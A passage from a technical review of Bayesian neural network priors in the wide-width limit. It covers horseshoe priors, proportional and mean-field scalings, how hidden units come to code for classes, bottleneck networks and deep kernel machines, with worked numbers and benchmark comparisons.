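*Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors* (Ghosh and Doshi-Velez, 2017) starts with more hidden units than necessary and lets the posterior switch some of them off, to avoid choosing the number of units by trial and error. The weights into unit k, including its bias, are Gaussian with standard deviation τ_k ν, where τ_k is specific to the unit and ν is shared by the whole layer. Both have half-Cauchy priors. A small ν shrinks the weights into every unit towards zero, but the heavy tail of τ_k allows a few units to have large weights. With ν = 0.01, for example, half of the units have a scale τ_k ν below 0.01, but about six in a thousand have a scale above 1.

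Ghosh and Doshi-Velez put the scale on the weights into a unit, while Neal put it on the weights out of it. For ReLU units the two choices are equivalent, because multiplying a unit's bias and input weights by τ_k multiplies its output by τ_k, which has the same effect as multiplying its output weights by τ_k. For step units, the same scaling of the bias and input weights has no effect, because it doesn't change where the unit jumps. For tanh units, a small scale brings the output close to zero, but a large one only makes the unit steeper, so its influence is still limited by its output weights, which have ordinary Gaussian priors in Ghosh and Doshi-Velez's model.

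The horseshoe prior has an infinitely tall peak at zero and heavy tails. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez argue that it needs the peak to push unneeded units to zero and the tails to keep the important ones from shrinking too. But in a very wide network with ν proportional to 1/H, the peak makes no difference, because only the tails determine how many units stay large. The horseshoe therefore has the same limit as Neal's prior with Cauchy weights, apart from the overall scale. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez infer ν from the data instead of reducing it with the width. The prior probability that ν is below 1/1000 is 0.06%, so a network of a thousand units loses only about 7 in log probability, however many examples there are.

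In their first test, Ghosh and Doshi-Velez fitted networks of up to 1,000 hidden units to 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. As the networks widened, predictions got worse quickly with Gaussian priors but only slightly with horseshoe priors. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior, because both sets of networks used mean-field variational inference. That approximation can itself make wide networks underfit, as Coker and colleagues proved for odd activation functions.

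In a second test, Ghosh and Doshi-Velez generated two classes of points from a network with two hidden units, so the number of units needed was known. They then trained networks with 15 and with 100 hidden units. The horseshoe prior switched off all but two units in both cases. The Gaussian prior switched off none, but on this easy problem it predicted the classes just as accurately in the 15-unit comparison.

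On the MNIST digits, with two hidden layers of 400, 800 or 1,200 units each, the horseshoe network made significantly fewer errors than one with Gaussian priors. It did about as well as a network that shrinks individual weights, but worse than a Gaussian network that uses a better approximation to the posterior, one that allows for dependence between weights. That Gaussian network also had lower error than the horseshoe network on six of ten standard regression data sets, and tied with it on three. On the data set about the energy use of buildings, its typical error was 0.54, compared with 1.99 for the horseshoe. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez attribute the gap to their own approximation, which treats all the weights and scales as independent. In these tests, the quality of the inference mattered at least as much as the choice of prior.

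### Why the scales are hard to learn

A scale affects the data only through the weights that share it. In Neal's version, once the m weights leaving a unit are known, 1/σ_j² again has a Gamma distribution, with shape (α + m)/2. With α = 1, the standard deviation of 1/σ_j² is 100% of its mean if there is one output, 43% if there are ten and 14% if there are a hundred. So a network with few outputs has only a few weights from which to estimate each scale. Scales on incoming weights can be estimated more precisely when there are many inputs. For example, a unit that takes an MNIST image as input has 784 input weights and a bias.

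But the more weights share a scale, the harder it is for a sampler to change that scale. Suppose a sampler alternates between drawing a scale given its 100 weights and drawing the weights given the scale. Each round changes the scale by only about 10%, in a random direction, so even without data a tenfold change takes on the order of 500 rounds. When the scale is small, the weights are confined to a small region around zero, and when it is large they spread out. The posterior is therefore shaped like a funnel, and no single step size suits both ends.

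Ghosh and Doshi-Velez partly avoid this problem by writing each weight as τ_k ν β, where β is a standard Gaussian variable independent of the scales. Changing τ_k then rescales all the unit's weights together. When they worked with the weights directly instead, they had trouble finding the two true units in the test above. Given the data, β and the scales still depend on each other, and an approximation that assumes independence leaves this out.

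*Structured Variational Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks with Horseshoe Priors* (Ghosh, Yao and Doshi-Velez, 2018) therefore uses an approximation that keeps the dependence between a unit's scale and its incoming weights. This approximation shrank unneeded units more strongly and made the networks more compact without worsening their predictions.

They also changed the prior, because heavy tails can do harm when data are scarce. A unit that escapes shrinkage altogether can have enormous weights, and small changes in the data then produce very different predictions. Their regularised horseshoe replaces the squared scale τ_k²ν² with

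c²τ_k²ν² / (c² + τ_k²ν²)

The capped squared scale is close to the original when τ_k ν is much smaller than c, and it never exceeds c². Even with the cap, the wide network does not become a Gaussian process. With c = 1 and ν = 1/H, the expected sum of the squared scales is 1 in the limit, the same as if every unit had variance 1/H. But on average about 6.3 units still have scales above 0.1, almost as many as without the cap. A modeller can therefore keep hidden features without infinite variance.

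### Large units that represent no clear feature

A unit with a large scale matters to the output but may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. In Winther's example, the linear part of the function accounts for about 95% of the variance of the noise-free output. One S-shaped unit with small input weights and a large output weight could produce nearly all of this linear part. That unit would be by far the largest in the network, but its input weights would blend those of the five true units.

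There is little evidence from images. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez plotted the incoming weights of the largest units in their MNIST networks. Under the horseshoe prior, these weights looked like digits or several digits superimposed, while the network that shrinks individual weights learned edges at various angles. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez suggest the digit-like units may make a network more interpretable, but they didn't test this. A unit that responds to several superimposed digits is not obviously easier to understand than an edge detector.

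## Gaussian priors under other ways of taking the limit

Heavy tails and unit-specific scales both replace the independent Gaussian prior. Physicists who study neural networks often keep the prior and attribute the problem to the limit instead. An actual network has a finite width H and a finite number n of observations. Neal's limit, in which H grows while n stays fixed, is only one way to approximate it, and an odd one for a network with 1,000 hidden units and 50,000 training images, where n is much larger than H.

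This view partly changes the question, because Neal wanted a prior that a Bayesian could defend before knowing how much data there would be. A limit that ties the width to the amount of data may describe trained networks better, but it doesn't supply such a prior.

### Letting the data grow with the width

If the number of training examples n grows in proportion to the number of hidden units H, the influence of the data stays in balance with the prior's penalty for moving many units. In *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, Ariosto (2024) argues for this limit because n and the number of units in a layer are usually comparable in modern networks.

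In a linear network with one output, the data can change only the kernel's scale. Take one hidden layer whose units output their total inputs unchanged, with no biases and with output weights v_j of standard deviation H^(−1/2). With the output weights held fixed and the input weights random, the output is a Gaussian process with covariance Q K(x, x′), where K is the infinite-width kernel and Q = Σ_j v_j². Under the prior, Q has mean 1 and variance 2/H. So at every width, the network is a Gaussian process with kernel K multiplied by a random number, √Q. Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs*, where every hidden layer contributes an independent factor of this kind.

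The posterior of Q shows how the balance works. Suppose the observations t have no noise and there are at least as many inputs as observations. When H and n are large, the most probable Q minimises

H(Q − log Q) + n log Q + tᵀK⁻¹t / Q

The first term comes from the prior and the other two from the likelihood. Let s = tᵀK⁻¹t/n, which is about 1 if the observations are as large as the prior expects. Setting the derivative to zero gives

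Q² − (1 − n/H) Q − (n/H) s = 0

The table solves this for s = 4, which means observations twice as large as expected.

| Observations per hidden unit, n/H | Most probable Q |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.26 |
| 100 | 3.89 |

In Neal's limit, the number of observations per hidden unit, n/H, goes to zero, and Q stays at 1 whatever the data. As n/H grows large, Q approaches 4, the value that fits the data best.

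Multiplying the kernel by one adjustable number, Q, doesn't achieve much, however. Der and Lee noted that this leaves the mean prediction from noise-free data unchanged. With noise, it changes the mean prediction in the same way as dividing the noise variance by Q. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same point about an approximation in which the kernel becomes K/(1 + C/H), where C depends on the data. It adds that the output variance does not simply scale in this way, a finding it credits to Rubin and colleagues.

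When Q is a matrix, the data can adjust more than a single number. In a network with several outputs, Q links the outputs to one another, as in the work by Baglioni and colleagues described earlier. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position of the input, the kernel is a sum of terms, one for each pair of positions, and the data can adjust the weight of each pair separately. For an input with ten positions, Q has 55 separate entries instead of one, so the network can learn which parts of the input matter and which go together. Bassetti and colleagues prove this for linear convolutional networks. Physicists had earlier derived a similar result for nonlinear ones with a single hidden layer.

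For nonlinear networks, most of this theory relies on approximations. Ariosto uses them to derive a closed formula for the prediction error of a network with one hidden layer, and to link deep networks to Student-t processes, which are Gaussian processes multiplied by a single random number. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats deep networks in the proportional limit by assuming a Wishart distribution, the matrix counterpart of the distribution of Q.

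The proportional limit restores only a weak form of feature learning, and only in the layer as a whole, because all the hidden units share the same Q. By Nguyen and Barbier's condition, the data reveal individual units only when n is comparable to the number of input weights. If the number of inputs also grows, this requires far more than one example per unit. Finite width also did not improve accuracy in the image experiments by Baglioni and colleagues.

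### Dividing the output by the width

The data can also keep up with the prior if the modeller strengthens the likelihood. In what physicists call the mean-field scaling, the network is

f(x) = (1/H) Σ_j v_j h_j(x)

The output weights v_j keep the same standard deviation ω at every width, and the modeller multiplies the log likelihood by H, as if the noise variance were σ²/H instead of σ². The number of observations can stay fixed.

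The function now depends on the hidden units only through ρ, the distribution of their parameters (v, a, u) across the layer, because f(x) is the average of v h(x) under ρ. To find the posterior of ρ, suppose for simplicity that there are finitely many kinds of unit and that kind k has prior probability p_k. The probability that H independent units divide into fractions ρ_k is a multinomial probability, which for large H is roughly

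exp(−H Σ_k ρ_k log(ρ_k/p_k))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ, prior). The strengthened likelihood contributes a factor exp(−H loss(ρ)), where loss(ρ) = Σ_i (t_i − f(x_i))²/(2σ²). The posterior of ρ is therefore roughly proportional to

exp(−H [loss(ρ) + KL(ρ, prior)])

As H grows, the posterior concentrates on the distribution that minimises loss(ρ) + KL(ρ, prior). With an ordinary likelihood, the exponent would be −loss(ρ) − H KL(ρ, prior), so the KL term would dominate and ρ would converge to the prior, as Hron and colleagues proved.

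We can find the minimiser by setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero:

ρ(v, a, u) ∝ prior(v, a, u) × exp( v Σ_i α_i h(x_i) ), where α_i = (t_i − f(x_i))/σ²

In the limit, each unit is an independent draw from this reweighted prior. The α's depend on f, and f depends on ρ, so one has to solve for all three together. Under Neal's scaling, the data also reweight the prior on each unit's hidden weights, but the exponent shrinks as 1/H.

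In the switch example, we take step units with uniformly distributed jumps, ω = 1 and σ = 0.1, and observe −1 at x = 0 and +1 at x = 0.5 and x = 1. Solving the equations puts 72% of the units' jumps to the left of 0.5, compared with 50.005% under Neal's scaling at a width of 10,000. Of the units on the left that jump upwards, 92% have positive output weights, compared with 50.8% under Neal's scaling. The units have moved together, although each contributes only about 1/H to the output (less than the H^(−1/2) of Neal's scaling) and so remains negligible.

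The predictions also lose their uncertainty. The function is close to 1 at x = 0.75 and close to 0 at x = 0.25, with standard deviations of order H^(−1/2) at both points. This confidence is justified at 0.75, but at 0.25 the posterior puts almost all its probability near 0, a value the switch never takes. The best guesses are nearly the same as those of the Gaussian process with the matched kernel.

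### How units come to code for classes

In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) examined how single units behave under this scaling. They also let n grow with the width. They gave the output weights a prior variance that shrinks as n increases, so that these weights would not grow and cancel the factor of 1/H.

They call the set of classes that activate a unit its code. In their main test, networks learned to sort artificial inputs into three classes. Each hidden layer had as many units as there were inputs, 200 in the linear networks and 500 in the others. The result depended on the activation function:

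- In linear networks, every unit responds to all the classes, with a strength that varies smoothly from unit to unit.
- In networks with S-shaped units, large groups of units share the same code. Most units respond to two of the three classes, and all the units in a group have nearly the same output weights.
- In ReLU networks, three units carry the task, one for each class. The other 497 hardly distinguish between the classes.

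So ReLU networks recover hidden features in Neal's sense, with independent Gaussian priors on all the weights. A single ReLU unit can produce an output of ordinary size if its output weight and its total input are both of order √H, since their product cancels the factor of 1/H. The log prior falls with the square of each weight, so such a unit lowers it by an amount of order H, the same order as the other terms in the exponent. An S-shaped unit can't exceed 1, so its output weight would have to be of order H, which would lower the log prior by an amount of order H². The formula in terms of ρ doesn't account for the large ReLU units, because three units among H make no visible difference to the distribution across the layer.

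The codes also depend on details of the task. In a network with S-shaped units, van Meegen and Sompolinsky changed the target value for the wrong classes from 0.5 to 0.1 and kept the target for the right class at 1. The network then used six codes, three of which marked a single class. Above a critical noise level, the codes disappeared.

These representations improved predictions only a little. On the digits 0, 1 and 2 from MNIST, with 100 training images and 100 hidden units, the networks had lower error than the corresponding Gaussian processes, mostly because their predictions had lower variance. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky proved that the mean prediction of linear networks exactly matches the Gaussian process's, and for the other two kinds of network it was not much better.

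CIFAR-10 was harder. With S-shaped units and 100 training images from three classes, the codes appeared on the training images but not on new ones. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on all 50,000 images from ten classes, reached only 45% accuracy. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky suggest that the learned codes may be more useful for new tasks with few examples, but they didn't test this.

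### Whether the adapted layer predicts better

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, report a clearer benefit. They keep n fixed and let the width go to infinity under the same scaling. The mean prediction still follows the usual Gaussian process formula, but with a kernel adapted to the data. They find this kernel by solving a min-max problem that balances the fit to the data against the distance from the prior, much as the formula for ρ does.

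A parameter γ_0 sets how strongly the data change the kernel. In the simplest case, a linear network with one hidden layer, uncorrelated inputs and no noise, the kernel grows only in the direction of the labels. If the label vector has length 1, the kernel grows in that direction by a factor of 1.08 at γ_0 = 0.3, 1.6 at γ_0 = 1 and 4.5 at γ_0 = 4. At γ_0 = 0, we recover the fixed kernel.

Lauditi and colleagues compared the predictors on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cars. The adapted kernel matched a trained network of 5,000 units and had a lower test loss than the fixed kernel, except in a range of small sample sizes, where adapting the kernel caused overfitting. They object to theories of the proportional limit in which the mean prediction is the same as with a fixed kernel, and they count van Meegen and Sompolinsky's among them. But van Meegen and Sompolinsky claim exact equality only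 for linear networks, so for nonlinear networks the two groups disagree about how much adapting the kernel helps.

How many examples the adapted layer needs is a separate question. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) approaches it with scaling arguments. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, give a general answer for functions of d inputs that are each −1 or +1. They measure the complexity of a target function by

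−(1/H) log P(mean squared error ≤ ε)

where P is the probability under the prior. This is the prior's cost per hidden unit of coming close to the target. For a fixed number of layers, and bounded activation functions such as tanh, they prove that an infinitely wide network can learn a family of functions from a number of examples polynomial in d exactly when networks of polynomial size can compute those functions.

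No fixed kernel has this property. For example, small networks can compute parity functions, which depend on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs equal −1. But Vaintrob and Hänni cite proofs that fixed-kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn these functions.

In one half of their proof, they turn a small network into a wide one by replacing each unit with a large group of near-copies. A wide network could thus imitate Winther's five-unit function by devoting a fifth of its units to each of the five. The prior penalty per unit doesn't grow with the width, and the strengthened likelihood can outweigh it. In the other half, they start with a wide network that has learned the function, select polynomially many units, keep what those units have learned from the data, and replace the rest with fresh draws from the prior. The resulting small network computes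 nearly the same function at every input.

In such a network, each unit is negligible but may still be interpretable, like the many step units that all jump at the same place. The theorem is about exact posteriors and polynomial growth. Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that practical training finds the posterior or that the constants are small enough to be useful.

### Whether a likelihood tied to the width is Bayesian

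One objection to multiplying the log likelihood by H is that measurement noise does not depend on the number of hidden units. The multiplication counts every observation H times, so with 10,000 units, the three observations of the switch count as 30,000. This is why the uncertainty disappears, even at inputs where nobody has observed the function.

A little algebra, based on how Bassetti and colleagues write the scaling, makes the objection sharper. Let g = √H f, which is the output under Neal's scaling. Then

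H (t − f)² / σ² = (√H t − g)² / σ²

The mean-field network is Neal's network with an ordinary likelihood and observations multiplied by √H. With 10,000 units, observations of −1 and +1 become −100 and +100, and the network has to fit them under a prior with a standard deviation of 1. The hidden units adapt because values this large would otherwise be extremely improbable.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods*, reply that a stronger likelihood can come from a valid probabilistic model. They copy the network's output in proportion to its number of hidden units, and copy the labels to match. Bayes' rule then applies without modification. But each copy has its own output weights, so this justifies multiplying the likelihood after averaging over the output weights. The mean-field scaling has a single set of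 output weights, so the construction supports it only by analogy.

Lauditi and colleagues offer a different justification. Their posterior is the distribution that gradient descent with weight decay and added noise eventually reaches, so it can describe the outcome of training even if nobody believes the prior.

Both replies have merit, but neither makes the uncertainty trustworthy, because copying labels adds no information. At any one width, the posterior is legitimate for a modeller who believes the noise is very small and the function is nearly flat. The objection does hold against using the limit as a statement of belief, which is how Neal meant to use it.

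### Keeping one layer narrow

An ordinary likelihood and a fixed data set are enough if one hidden layer stays narrow. Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020), in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*, consider networks in which a layer of B units, the bottleneck, lies between layers that become infinitely wide. The part below the bottleneck then converges to B independent Gaussian processes z_1(x), …, z_B(x), and the part above it to a Gaussian process F that takes the z's as its inputs. The whole network is

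f(x) = F(z_1(x), …, z_B(x))

This composition is a deep Gaussian process. Each part converges by the earlier theorems, so most of the proof shows that the limit of the composition is the composition of the limits.

Given the z's, the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) is the kernel of F evaluated at z(x) and z(x′). The z's are random under the prior, so the data can change them and with them the kernel. The same z's also feed every output, so the outputs remain dependent. For a ReLU bottleneck with no biases or added noise and weights of standard scale, the formula of Agrawal and colleagues for the correlation between the squares of two outputs at the same input reduces to

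5 / (2B + 15)

This is 0.29 for one bottleneck unit, 0.14 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. The outputs themselves are uncorrelated, so one output can indicate where another changes but not in which direction, as the heater and fan example requires. The dependence disappears as B grows, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that the network becomes an ordinary Gaussian process again.

With this approach, single units again have a noticeable effect, but only in the narrow layer, and they may still be hard to interpret. If the bottleneck units are linear, rotating the z's doesn't change the prior. For instance, we could replace z_1 and z_2 with (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and (z_1 − z_2)/√2. We can then learn from the data which space the bottleneck units span, but not which axes to use for it. An activation function in the bottleneck removes this symmetry.

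To test whether a bottleneck suits real data, Agrawal and colleagues computed the evidence for different widths on three small data sets, choosing the best weight and noise variances for each network. The evidence was highest at B = 8 for measurements of iris flowers and at B = 64 for house prices in Boston. For an artificial set of 120 points on two interlocked rings, it was highest at B = 1,024, a width that hardly makes the layer a bottleneck. They didn't report how accurately the networks in these tests predicted new data.

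Theory gives a stronger reason to expect better predictions. Carefully calibrated deep Gaussian processes learn functions of the form h(g_1(x_1) + … + g_d(x_d)) at nearly the best possible rate, while ordinary Gaussian processes do not. A bottleneck of width one suits this form well because z can learn the sum and F can learn h.

The narrow layer has drawbacks too. The posterior no longer has a simple formula, and early methods for deep Gaussian processes could handle only a few hundred observations, though later approximations handle far more. Agrawal and colleagues also cite results that composing many Gaussian processes can make the prior degenerate, so adding more bottlenecks does not always help. The modeller also has to choose B, and so must again decide how much to limit the network's size.

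### Learning the kernels themselves

Deep kernel machines, the method that Yang and colleagues derived from their limit with copied labels, do away with hidden units altogether. Each layer ℓ has only a matrix G_ℓ, which records how similar the layer's representations of every two training inputs are. In a standard infinitely wide network, each G_ℓ equals K(G_(ℓ−1)), a fixed function of the matrix before it. A deep kernel machine instead chooses all the matrices together to maximise

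log p(t | G_L) − Σ_ℓ ν_ℓ KL( N(0, G_ℓ), N(0, K(G_(ℓ−1))) )

where L is the number of hidden layers. The first term rewards matrices that make the labels probable. The others penalise each matrix for departing from the value it would have in the standard limit. The constant ν_ℓ is the layer's width relative to the number of label copies, and a very large value brings back the fixed kernel.

The formula again comes from weighing the prior against the likelihood. For deep Gaussian processes, the log prior of the matrices grows in proportion to the width, and dividing it by the width gives the sum of divergences. An ordinary log likelihood would vanish after the same division, but copying the labels makes it grow with the width too, so it keeps its original size.

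This lets the data change the kernel much more than the single factor Q does. Take one layer with a linear kernel function, one output, no noise, 100 observations and ν = 10. Suppose also that the observations are exactly as large as the fixed kernel predicts, so that Q would stay at 1. After a change of coordinates that turns the fixed kernel into the identity matrix, the best G is 3.6 times as large in the direction of the observed values and 0.9 times as large in every other direction. These data are no reason to change the kernel. The change comes from counting copies of the labels as independent evidence, which shows why such a method can overfit.

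The features exist only in the layer as a whole. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky point out that a layer in which each class activates one unit has the same kernel, up to overall scale, as a layer in which each class activates half of the units. A deep kernel machine therefore learns which inputs are similar but has no hidden features in Neal's sense.

Yang and colleagues compared the deep kernel machine with a deep Gaussian process that had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, using 50 observations from a data set about yachts. Training greatly changed the deep Gaussian process's similarity matrices, and the deep kernel machine learned nearly the same matrices.

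For images, the method needs approximations, because the matrices grow with the number of training examples. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) replaces most of the training images with a smaller set of learned artificial data points. It reports 99% accuracy on MNIST, 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024) addresses overfitting by adding noise to the learned matrices during training. It also uses faster, less precise arithmetic, which allows longer training.

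| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Infinitely wide network with a fixed kernel | 91.2% |
| Deep kernel machine, 2023 | 92.7% |
| Deep kernel machine with added noise, 2024 | 94.5% |
| ResNet, a standard finite network | about 95% |

On CIFAR-100, Milsom and colleagues raised the accuracy to 75.3%. They conclude that other methods can do as well as neural networks on such tasks if they can learn representations. The results support this, since learning the kernel closed most of the gap on CIFAR-10 without any hidden units. But the fixed-kernel result comes from a different study with its own design, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of learning the kernel. The 2023 work did not include ImageNet, whose larger images would have required more efficient computation.
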